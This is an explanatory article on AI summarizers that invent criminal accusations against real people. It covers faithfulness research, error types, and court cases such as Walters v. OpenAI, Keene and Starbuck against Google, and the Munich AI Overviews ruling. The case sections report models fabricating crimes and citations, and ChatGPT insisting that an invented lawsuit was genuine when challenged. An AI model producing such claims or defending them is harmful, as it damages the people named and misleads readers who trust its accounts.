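# Fabricated accusations against real people in AI summaries of documents

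## What a fabricated accusation in a summary is

A fabricated accusation in a summary is a claim that a named person committed a crime or another serious wrong, when that claim appears nowhere in the source. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make these accusations when they summarize news articles, court filings, search results and recordings of meetings. Some of the people accused have gone to court over them, and engineers have built automatic checks that compare a summary with its source.

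*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition of summarization as producing a shorter version of a document while preserving its information content. Early programs mostly copied the important sentences from the document, a method called extraction. Language models usually write new sentences, which researchers call abstractive summarization. An extract can mislead by leaving out the sentence next to one it copies, but unlike an abstractive summary, it cannot contain a sentence that wasn't in the document.

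Grounded summarization adds the rule that a summary should contain only what the source supports. The source may be one document, a set of search results or a transcript. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests grounded writing against a strict form of this rule. The model must keep outside knowledge out of its answer, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document, and one ungrounded claim fails the whole answer.

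In an invented example, Dana Reyes, an auditor, tells a town council that £40,000 is missing from a fund. Paul Orme runs the fund. Police are investigating and have charged nobody. The local newspaper prints only these facts, and a reader asks a language model to summarize the article.

The article contains very little about Orme. He runs a fund, and money is missing from it. Neither Reyes nor the police have accused him of taking it. Many readers will suspect him anyway, but their suspicion is not in the article.

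### Faithful and true

A claim in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true. A claim can be one without being the other. If Reyes has miscounted and the £40,000 is in another account, then "£40,000 is missing from the fund" is faithful but false. If police charge Orme a week after the article appears, then "Orme has been charged" is true but unfaithful in a summary of that article.

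In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for the first relation. The tester first fixes the time the sentence refers to and replaces pronouns with what they stand for, since "he is under investigation" can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. The tester then puts "According to the source" in front of the sentence and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. The test does not measure whether the sentence is true, and Rashkin and colleagues left the trustworthiness of the source to a separate evaluation.

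Researchers often call both kinds of failure "hallucination", which causes confusion. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. The researchers propose that every test specify in advance which "world" determines what is true, how much of it the model sees, and which source prevails when sources conflict. In summarization, the document is the world, the model sees all of it, and the document prevails.

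Researchers have not settled on how to use the term "hallucination". In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) wanted to exclude factuality from the definition because judging it requires an authority outside the model, and people may dispute that authority. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) instead treats "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination" as two types of hallucination. "Unsupported claim" is a plainer name for a statement in a summary that the source neither states nor implies.

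For accusations, faithfulness is the more useful of the two relations to start from, because anyone can read the article and see that it doesn't claim Orme took the money. Someone summarizing the article isn't in a position to know whether Orme did.

### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

The article supports neither "Orme was charged with theft" nor "Orme, convicted of fraud in 2015," but a reader can use it to refute only the first. The theft claim contradicts the article's sentence about police having charged nobody, while the article contains nothing about 2015.

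The usual technical terms for this contrast are "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination. Maynez and colleagues called an error intrinsic if it misused material in the document and extrinsic if it added material that was not there. Their example was a news story about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system made an intrinsic error by describing his rival Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor", combining a man and an office that both appear in the story. Another made an extrinsic error by calling the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", using a first name that does not appear in the story. Paraphrases, and anything a reader could infer from the document, did not count as errors.

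Later authors defined the terms differently. Many now use "intrinsic" only for outright contradiction of the source. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data, so in their scheme a contradiction of the article and an unsupported addition to it can both be intrinsic. Because the original usage and these two are incompatible, "contradicts the source" and "goes beyond the source" are safer terms than "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

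Additions are also hard to classify under formal definitions. Liu and colleagues label each claim in an output true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates only if at least one claim is false. Orme's invented 2015 conviction seems to be "unknown", and would be "false" only if we assume the article is complete. Liu and colleagues do assume this in their own summarization example, where the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events", but it is unclear whether a fraud case from 2015 belongs to "the events". This definition suits the subject poorly because it might not count an invented conviction as a hallucination. It is better to ask only whether the source supports the claim.

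Some additions are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". A model's summary of it added his first name and his title, President of the European Commission, and both were correct. They checked 2,838 names, dates, places and numbers in summaries by BART, a summarizer of that period, and found 441 that were true but not supported by the source, and 421 that were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues, working with older systems and judging whole summaries, had found that more than 90 percent of additions were wrong. These systems are long out of date, but the question of whether a summary should be allowed true additions still applies to newer ones. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on it, though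 both groups thought true additions should be allowed because background helps the reader.

That view is reasonable for Mr Juncker's first name but works badly for crimes. A reader who sees "convicted of fraud in 2015" in a summary will assume that the newspaper reported it and an editor approved it. Neither is true, and even if some Paul Orme did commit fraud in 2015, the summary gives no reason to think it was this one. The claim therefore counts as a fabricated accusation even if it later turns out to be true.

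### What counts as an accusation

A fabricated accusation is an unsupported claim that an identifiable real person committed a crime or other serious wrong. An unsupported claim that someone has accused, charged or convicted the person also counts, because it links the person to the wrong almost as strongly as a direct statement does.

A person can be identifiable even if the summary gets their name wrong. If it calls the head of the fund Mark Orme, neighbours may still recognize Paul from the mention of the fund, and any real Mark Orme in the town could be mistaken for the person accused.

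The definition covers errors from more than one category in the usual classifications, which sort claims by their relation to a reference text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes these classifications for leaving out the text's effect on its reader. An accusation can also harm the person it names, who may never see the summary. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) tries to account for such harm by listing defamation under "ethical violations", separately from contextual inconsistencies. But "Orme was charged with theft" is inconsistent with its context and may also be defamatory, because the kind of error and the seriousness of the claim are separate properties of a sentence.

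A fabricated accusation also differs from a false accusation that the summary faithfully repeats. In a variant of the example, Reyes wrongly tells the council that Orme took the money, and the article reports what she said. "Reyes accused Orme of taking the money" is then a faithful summary, but "Orme took the money" is not, because the article supports only the claim that Reyes said so. If the newspaper itself states as fact that Orme took the money, then "Orme took the money" is a faithful summary, though it is still false. Orme is no better off, but the falsehood began with the newspaper, and comparing the summary with the article would not reveal it.

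The opposite error is omitting an accusation. If the article reported a charge against Orme and the summary dropped it, or softened it to "questions about the fund", the summary would also misrepresent the article.

### Four kinds of error

The table again uses the original article, in which Reyes reports the loss, Orme runs the fund, and police are investigating but have not charged anyone.

| Kind of error | Sentence in the summary | What the article supports |
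|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | "Reyes is accused of taking £40,000." | Reyes reported that the money was missing. |
| Raised certainty | "Orme was charged with theft." | Police are investigating and have charged nobody. |
| Invented event or merged namesake | "Orme, convicted of fraud in 2015, runs the fund." | Orme runs the fund. The article contains nothing about his past. |
| Wrong person | "£40,000 is missing from a fund run by Mark Orme." | Paul Orme runs the fund. |
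| None (faithful) | "An auditor told the council that £40,000 is missing from a fund run by Paul Orme. Police are investigating and have charged nobody." | All of it. |

Most of these have counterparts in the classification that Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov based on linguistics in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021). They describe a sentence as a relation with participants and circumstances, and classify errors by which part is wrong.

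In the first row, the participants are wrong. Every name and number in "Reyes is accused of taking £40,000" comes from the article, but the summary makes the person who raised the alarm the suspect. The article doesn't rule out that somebody accused Reyes, so the summary misuses the source more than it flatly contradicts it.

A summary that raises the certainty of a claim can misstate the relation, as when "investigate" becomes "charge", or it can misstate what linguists call modality, the marking of a claim as fact, possibility or allegation. Liu and colleagues, discussing how to break an output into claims for checking, insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. News about crime depends on such differences, from a loss to an inquiry, a suspect, a charge and a conviction. A summary has to be short, which can favor "charged" over the longer "police are investigating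 and have charged nobody".

The 2015 conviction is what Pagnoni and colleagues call an out-of-article error. The model may have generated a conviction that never happened, or it may have attributed to this Paul Orme the real conviction of another man with the same name. The summary would read the same in either case.

"Mark Orme" is another wrong participant, but this name does not appear in the article. The sentence in the table only places a stranger under suspicion, which is a borderline accusation. If the article had reported a charge against Paul, the same error would have put a false charge against Mark in the summary.

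The kinds combine freely. "Mark Orme, convicted of stealing £40,000" contains two or three of them, depending on how one counts.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the instruction, the source and the text written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities also depend on what the model learned in training, when it was adjusted to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Suppose a summary so far reads "Paul Orme, who runs the fund, was". The article makes "not charged" more likely, but crime reports in the training text, where missing money and a police inquiry are often followed by a charge, may make "charged" more likely. Both influences are mixed into a single set of probabilities, and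 the finished sentence doesn't show which had more influence. The chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues, so "charged" makes "with theft" likely. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls this a snowball effect, in which an early mistake leads to further ones. Jacovi and colleagues point out that training to predict the next token encourages plausible text in general and does not aim directly at fidelity to a document. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the errors to fitting a model to the patterns of language rather than to producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do.

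### Summarizing a source and answering from memory

Asking a model "Who is Paul Orme?" without supplying a document is different from asking for a summary. Without a search tool, the model can answer only from what it has learned. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Because there was no source to compare them with, the dates could be judged only on whether they were true.

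One model can be better than another at answering from a document but worse at answering from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models on both in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave grounded answers to 69.9 percent of requests about a supplied document and correct answers to 30.7 percent of a set of deliberately hard questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 percent on documents and 57.1 percent from memory. Newer models have replaced both, but these results are reason enough not to judge a model's summaries by its general knowledge.

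In practice, a model's summary always draws partly on memory. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had two models summarize 25 classic books, once from memory alone and once from the full text, with instructions not to use any previous knowledge of the book. Summaries from the full text were more complete on average. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, however, some combinations of writing model and judging model picked the summary from memory in nearly every comparison. The judges were asked about completeness, so this isn't evidence that those summaries were more accurate. But it does show that a model can write a detailed summary of a famous book without being given the text, and a reader who sees only the summary may not be able to tell.

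It is less clear how much models draw on memory when they have the source. Fu and colleagues cite work in which models tended to rely on the supplied text over their own knowledge, and they call the interaction between the two an open question. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) cites other studies in which models often reverted to stored knowledge even though the relevant text was supplied. What a model remembers about *The Count of Monte Cristo* at least concerns the right book, but what it remembers about a local fund manager like Paul Orme may concern someone else with the same name, or nobody in particular.

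## Documented cases and what courts decided

Since 2023, people and companies have sued OpenAI and Google over accusations against them in AI-written text. Most sued for defamation, which in American law means, roughly, that the defendant was at fault in communicating a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff to someone else. A Georgia court decided one of these suits, *Walters v. OpenAI*, on the evidence. In *Keene*, *Murray* and *Starbuck*, three suits against Google or its parent company Alphabet, the plaintiffs' accounts are still allegations.

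### A lawsuit the model could not open

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the foundation's board, wanted ChatGPT to summarize the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of what happened. It is one side's brief, but it quotes the chat logs and sworn testimony.

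Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which produced an accurate summary of the claims against the attorney general. He then opened a new chat and pasted only a link to the complaint. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and its first reply was that it could not read documents online. When Riehl entered the link again with no other text, the reply contained an apology and a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he entered the link once more, the reply named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's for more than a decade.

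Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him. When Riehl asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters, it produced one. Riehl looked up the case number ChatGPT had given and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. When he objected that none of this matched the document, ChatGPT called it "a genuine legal complaint" against Walters.

The model invented this event in elaborate detail. The case is a poor example of a model misreading a source, because the model had no source text in the second chat. The pasted text and the bare link concerned the same lawsuit and were entered on the same day, but only the link led to an accusation. This suggests that the missing text may have contributed to the error, but it is only one comparison, and the error did not recur when Riehl and Walters re-entered the same words the next day.

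In effect, Riehl received an answer from the model's memory, formatted as a summary. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority about a similar answer, given without a request for a summary. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. It correctly gave his home town and number of children. Because Holmen had supplied no document, the story was false but did not misrepresent a source.

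Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, which ended the case without a trial. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) identifies three independent reasons for the ruling.

Cason found that no reasonable reader would have taken the output for fact. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl had seen disclaimers about incorrect information, that the model first replied that it could not open the link, and that he established within about an hour and a half that the claims were untrue. He never published them. Cason also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor "actual malice", which public figures must prove under the American constitution. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Finally, she found that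 Walters could not recover damages, because he had testified that he was not claiming to have been harmed and had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court refused to hold a developer automatically liable for every hallucination its model produces. According to the post, the order also implies that taking steps against hallucination rules out actual malice. That rule would favor developers, since every large developer takes such steps.

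The first reason depends heavily on who Riehl was. He had the real complaint, had read the press release about it, and knew as a board member who managed the foundation's money. A stranger trying to find out what the lawsuit was about would have had the same disclaimers but none of that knowledge. Cason did not have to decide what such a reader would have believed.

### Search answers that accuse the wrong person

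Most of the later cases involve search. A search engine finds web pages that match a query, and a model writes an answer from them. Google calls these answers AI Overviews and shows them above its list of links.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years reporting on criminal trials. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it would pick up the articles on his culture blog. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, a man who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital, and an undertaker who had exploited grieving women. It also gave his full address and phone number.

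heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains where these crimes came from. They were real, and the people who had committed or stood trial for them were defendants in cases that Bernklau had covered. His name stood on the articles, close to theirs, and the answer gave him their part. One version had him confessing in court, "ashamed and remorseful". This is the swapped-roles error in a pure form, the same one that turns the auditor in the invented example into the suspect. heise online points out that lawyers and judges could suffer it too, since their names also appear beside those of defendants. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to act on Bernklau's criminal complaint because no human being had written the text.

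James Keene's case may have a similar origin. Keene went to prison on a drug charge in the 1990s, and the FBI had him befriend another prisoner, the suspected serial killer Larry Hall, in the hope of a confession. Apple TV dramatized the story in *Black Bird*. Keene is now suing Google in federal court in Illinois over a series of AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) quotes the Overviews from his complaint. He alleges that one in late May 2025 stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole "for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia", and that a later one stated that he was serving life for the murders of three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

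Keene also says that in June 2026 an Overview described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence there. Nobody has shown how the Overview came about, but a model that confused Keene, the informant, with Hall, the man he informed on, would produce that claim.

The words "according to Wikipedia" make the accusation worse because a reader who would doubt a chatbot may well trust an encyclopedia, and few people will open the article to check the attribution. If Keene's account is correct, the Overview made two false claims, one about him and one about what Wikipedia had published.

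Keene also alleges that between July and September 2026, Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and said he was sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. He did receive a ten-year sentence over marijuana, but he says that he never sold guns, was never charged with a weapons crime, and was never a kingpin. The alleged errors add weapons and kingpin status to a real conviction, so anyone who checked quickly would find that much of the description was true.

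Keene says he complained to Google on May 27 and May 31, 2025, and again that summer. He says Google privately apologized for an "unknown error". In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. According to Bot Mutiny, the ruling makes Keene a limited public figure who must prove actual malice, and the parties still dispute whether users saw a disclaimer. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, arguing that seventeen months of repeated errors after his warnings amount to recklessness. The complaint lists his damages as at least $2.5 million on one page and "$250.000.000" (punctuated that way in the original) on another. Google had not yet responded in mid-October.

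In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac said that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax, had cancelled his concert after confronting him with a Google AI Overview that described him as a sex offender, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. The First Nation later apologized to him publicly. As 105.9 The Region (2026) recounts his claim, the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and described him as being on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac says the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, which would mean the summary merged the two men.

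MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that he argued Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the summary, meaning that it should have expected people to pass the claim on. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* suggested the suit could test how courts treat liability for Overviews, but MacIsaac discontinued it on July 29 before it could do so. The Canadian Press (2026) reported this in August and said that neither he nor Google had immediately responded to requests for comment. We can't tell from the discontinuation alone whether he settled, ran out of money or came to doubt his case.

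The strongest ruling against Google so far came from a Munich court, which held it liable for defamation in an AI Overview. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* traces the case to a search on January 20, 2026, for a publishing company's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "fraud scheme". The publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond sued. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word for "scam", and the Overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for "dubious business practices". It then listed supposed tricks, such as subscription traps and content that stayed locked after customers had paid for it. The court found that the Overview had confused the publishers with other companies that were under suspicion.

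This is the wrong-person error with companies in place of people, so it falls just outside the definition of a fabricated accusation. The same error would happen just as easily with a person. The searcher includes a suspicion in the query, the search returns pages about fraud, and the model links those pages to the name.

Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The judges rejected this argument in June 2026. According to Connor in Deutsche Welle, they found that the Overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content" and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80 percent of the legal costs. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The ruling was not final when issued, and Google immediately said it would appeal. So (2026) reported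 Google's objections later in June in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

The Munich judges and Judge Cason gave nearly opposite weight to warnings, partly because the legal claims differed. Walters had to prove that OpenAI was at fault and sought damages for a past statement, while the publishers sought an injunction. The facts also differed, because Riehl had been told in the first reply that the model could not read his link, and he had the real document at hand. A customer deciding whether to subscribe to a magazine has only the Overview unless they open the links.

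Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has brought a similar suit against Google in the United States. Lambert writes in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the case was stalled in 2025 over whether a state or federal court should hear it.

### Accusations with no known origin

The false claims about Bernklau, MacIsaac and the Munich publishers were based on real wrongs that somebody else had committed or allegedly committed. The plaintiffs in two other suits say the claims about them had no factual basis at all.

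*Murray v. Alphabet* reached federal court in May 2026. Murray, who lives in Utah, alleges that an AI Overview accused him of sex crimes. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* highlights his claim that the allegations appear only in the Overview, rather than in a false post that Google summarized. If he can prove that, his case fits the definition of a fabricated accusation better than most. So far it rests on his complaint and the screenshots in it.

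The longest list of alleged fabrications comes from Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker who is suing Google in Delaware over 22 outputs that he dates between August 14 and October 17, 2025. According to one, at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct. According to others, he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and had pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment after shooting a man in the leg. Two mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says the sources cited for these claims were also invented. Google has not argued that any of the claims are true.

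The 22 outputs in Starbuck's suit come from 2025, after Google had folded Bard, its first chatbot, into its newer system, Gemini. Claims Journal (2026) nevertheless describes the suit as one over Bard, where the dispute began. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard had tied him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, wrote to him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

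It isn't clear how many of the outputs were summaries. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refers to all the products involved as "Google AI", including a chatbot based on Gemma, a separate family of Google models. Some of the outputs may have drawn on search results, and others may have come entirely from memory, like the answer about Holmen. The outputs describe invented events, but without the logs, nobody outside Google can say whether the model was given a source and departed from it.

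On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit, but her ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google also conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that.

Google's main argument was that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else saw the outputs. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements. He also said that two people, whom he did not name, had approached him about things they had read. One asked about assault allegations, and the other was apparently convinced that he had been at the Capitol. Finally, he cited the chatbot's own output, which put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917.

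Google replied that Starbuck could hardly ask the court to believe this output when his whole case was that the outputs were false. Adams let the figure stand because it was possible that the system tracked its users and had reported the number correctly. She did the same with an output describing a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disliked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, had called such passages "red herrings" when Starbuck filed the suit, and doubted that an AI's statements about the facts can count as evidence of them. That seems right, since a model that has just invented a conviction can also invent a user count. The figure helped Starbuck meet a very low standard, but it would be a mistake to cite it as a real measurement.

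Starbuck's evidence that Google had notice looks stronger. He says he wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, that its legal department received both letters, and that all 22 outputs came afterwards. If the right people at Google knew the system was generating these claims and did nothing to stop it, that could amount to actual malice. The Volokh Conspiracy had also identified this part of the complaint as a possible basis for liability. Starbuck would still have to show what the letters contained and who read them, and Adams had not seen the letters.

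Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams explained why it did not help. Cason had ruled after discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and knew which warnings Riehl had seen, whereas Adams had no record of any disclaimer. Delaware law also does not require that a reader believed the statement. And Walters had produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false, while Starbuck says he told Google in advance.

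A plaintiff can defeat a motion to dismiss and still lose the case, as Walters did. According to a brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the Georgia court denied OpenAI's motion in January 2024, sixteen months before it ruled for OpenAI on the evidence.

### News alerts and official records

In 2024 Apple added a feature to its phones that used AI to automatically condense groups of notifications into a line or two. That December, some users saw an alert under the BBC's name that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was in custody, charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC complained to Apple.

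The Mangione alert is the best known of these errors, but it isn't strictly a fabricated accusation. It falsely reported that a man harmed himself, which is not a crime or a wrong against anybody. An earlier alert is a better example. In November 2024, after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, Apple's summary of a *New York Times* notification read "Netanyahu arrested". This is the raised-certainty error, because the summary reported a warrant as an arrest.

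These two alerts come closest to a simple case of a system receiving a short, accurate text and returning a false one. They also carried the names of news organizations that had reported the story correctly, so the BBC had reason to complain even though the alert was about Mangione. Apple turned the feature off for news apps in January 2025. It brought the feature back in that year's major software update, but asked users to opt in for news and warned them that a summary may change a headline's meaning. Readers still have to notice errors themselves, which is hard to do from a lock screen.

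Agencies have also begun to use AI to draft police reports and case files, which may follow a person for years, whereas an alert disappears when the user swipes it away. The documented errors in these drafts are worrying, but they are not accusations. In Heber City, Utah, police were testing software that writes reports from body-camera recordings, and it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog. The film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Social workers in Britain told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that AI-written notes had contained warnings of suicidal thoughts their clients had never expressed.

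A recent court example involves a transcript rather than a summary. According to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*, Judge Paul Felix of Indiana noted in a July 2026 decision that the official transcript contained errors that looked like the work of generative AI. The case concerned a man who had sold drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. Felix reminded court reporters that proofreading is their job. Nobody reported that the errors falsely accused anyone. But judges in later proceedings rely on the transcript, and even a faithful summary of a faulty transcript could repeat its errors.

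The frog was harmless because no reader could believe it. A made-up line such as "The suspect admitted taking the money" would look like any other line in a police report. An officer who was at the scene might catch it, but a prosecutor reading the report a month later would have little reason to doubt it.

### What the cases share, and why they cannot show frequency

Several of the people falsely accused had a real connection to crime, though not as offenders. Bernklau reported on it and Keene informed on a suspect. MacIsaac shared a surname with an offender, and the Munich publishers' name appeared in a query beside a word for fraud. The false claims also included specific charges, sentences and places, and readers tend to assume that such details were looked up.

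None of the lawsuits involves a model shown to have received one complete document and added a crime to it. Riehl's first chat came closest, but the summary he got was accurate. In the search cases, the public has the output, or the plaintiff's transcription of it, but generally not the pages the model received, so it is hard to say whether a given accusation contradicted those pages, went beyond them, or repeated something in one of them. The suits are good evidence that such accusations reach real readers and can lead to a cancelled concert, but weaker evidence about how the accusations arise.

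These cases are almost useless for estimating how often fabricated accusations occur. Before anyone can sue, they must find out about the accusation, which may appear only on a stranger's screen. MacIsaac learned of his supposed convictions because the people who had booked him confronted him with them. If they had quietly hired another fiddler, he might never have known. Bernklau happened to look himself up. The person then needs a lawyer and a reason to think a suit is worth the trouble, which may be why the plaintiffs include a radio host, a prize-winning musician, an activist with a large following and a man whose life became a television series. A great deal has also been written about these people. Whether models make more errors about them than about a local fund manager is an open question that can't be settled from the court files.

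The suits could also mislead in the other direction, by making these errors look more common than they are. Starbuck lists 22 outputs from about two months but not how many queries it took to get them. Without that number, we can't calculate the error rate, and 22 false answers out of 30 would be far more serious than 22 out of 30,000. Repeated questioning can also produce errors that an ordinary user would never see, as when Riehl kept entering a link that the model had told him it could not open. The same prompt can produce an accusation one day and none the next, so a single screenshot shows that the error can happen but not how often.

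A defamation court decides whether a specific statement wronged the plaintiff, so it doesn't need to know how often AI summaries accuse people falsely. Measuring that would require checking a large sample of summaries about people against their sources, with the sample chosen regardless of whether anyone had complained.

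## Three views of how these errors should be measured and handled

Anyone who collected such a sample would still have to decide how to score it. Suppose two summaries of the article about the missing £40,000 each add one claim that the article does not support. One says that the council met on a Tuesday, and the other says that police have charged Paul Orme with theft. Most summarization benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, would score the two summaries the same. Several legal scholars and philosophers argue that claims like the one about Orme need separate attention. OpenAI and Google have defended themselves in court by pointing to warnings, links to sources and corrections.

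These positions overlap. A developer can count errors to measure them and also use warnings and corrections to limit the damage.

### Counting every unsupported claim alike

An invented weekday and an invented charge both fail FACTS Grounding and the "According to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues, because neither measures how much an error could hurt someone. Pagnoni and colleagues sort errors by kind, not by harm, so changing "investigate" to "charge" and changing "postpone" to "cancel" would both count as getting the relation wrong.

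People who count all errors equally seldom argue for the practice. A benchmark designer who wants to know whether a source supports a claim can count this way without believing that a wrong weekday is as bad as a false criminal charge. Still, there is a serious case for counting errors equally.

One argument for asking only about support is that it avoids any judgment of harm. "Orme faces questions over the fund" may or may not be an accusation. "Orme failed to report the loss" could be a crime, a breach of professional rules or a minor lapse, depending on his duties. An annotator, the person who labels a model's errors, would have to settle such questions before deciding whether a sentence accuses anyone of a serious wrong. The annotator only has to read the article to decide whether it supports the sentence. The worry that led Bang and colleagues to set factuality aside also applies to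 harm, since people would dispute who decides how harmful an error is.

Annotators should also agree more often on the simpler question. When careful annotators label the same sentence differently, a model's score depends partly on who did the labeling, and small differences between models' scores mean little.

Counting only accusations also leaves few errors to compare. If two models each summarize the same 1,000 articles, one might make 80 unsupported claims and the other 40, with one in twenty of each model's errors being an accusation. The gap between 80 and 40 is unlikely to be luck, but the gap between four accusations and two easily could be. A researcher who counted only accusations would need a far larger sample to show that the models differ.

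The same figures are the basis for the main practical argument for equal counting, which is that halving all errors would also halve the accusations, without anyone having to build a special test. This assumes that accusations stay at roughly one error in twenty as the total falls. That seems a natural expectation, because a model writes the weekday and the criminal charge by the same process.

Other kinds of errors also hurt people. A summary of medical notes can give the wrong dose, and a summary of a landlord's letter can give the wrong deadline. A researcher who gives accusations their own test will have trouble explaining why doses and deadlines don't get one, while counting every error equally at least covers them all.

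### Testing accusations separately

Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023) makes the fullest legal case for treating accusations as a separate problem. Several proposals by Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, would require developers to handle accusations differently from other claims. However, he was asking when AI companies should be liable for libel, not how to score summaries, and many of his examples are answers that models gave from memory.

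Much of his argument concerns negligence. No employee of an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before it goes out, so Volokh looks for carelessness in the design of the system, as courts do when a badly designed product injures someone. The plaintiff would have to identify a precaution that the company could reasonably have taken. *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses some possible precautions. A program could check that any quotation it attributes to someone appears in its training data. If that proves infeasible, it could stop using quotation marks except in fiction, because readers take them to mean that the words are real. In many of the tests Volokh ran on 2023 systems, most of the quotations were wrong.

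Volokh asked ChatGPT-4 for ten American law professors with criminal convictions. It named two and said that one had faced plagiarism allegations in 2004, though no conviction. When Volokh asked for more about the allegations, it apologized and said there had been none. As a further precaution, specifically for accusations, he suggests that software could scan each output for language that looks like an allegation of misconduct and have the system recheck those passages before anyone reads them. The software would have to recognize accusations, which a benchmark that counts all errors alike does not need to do.

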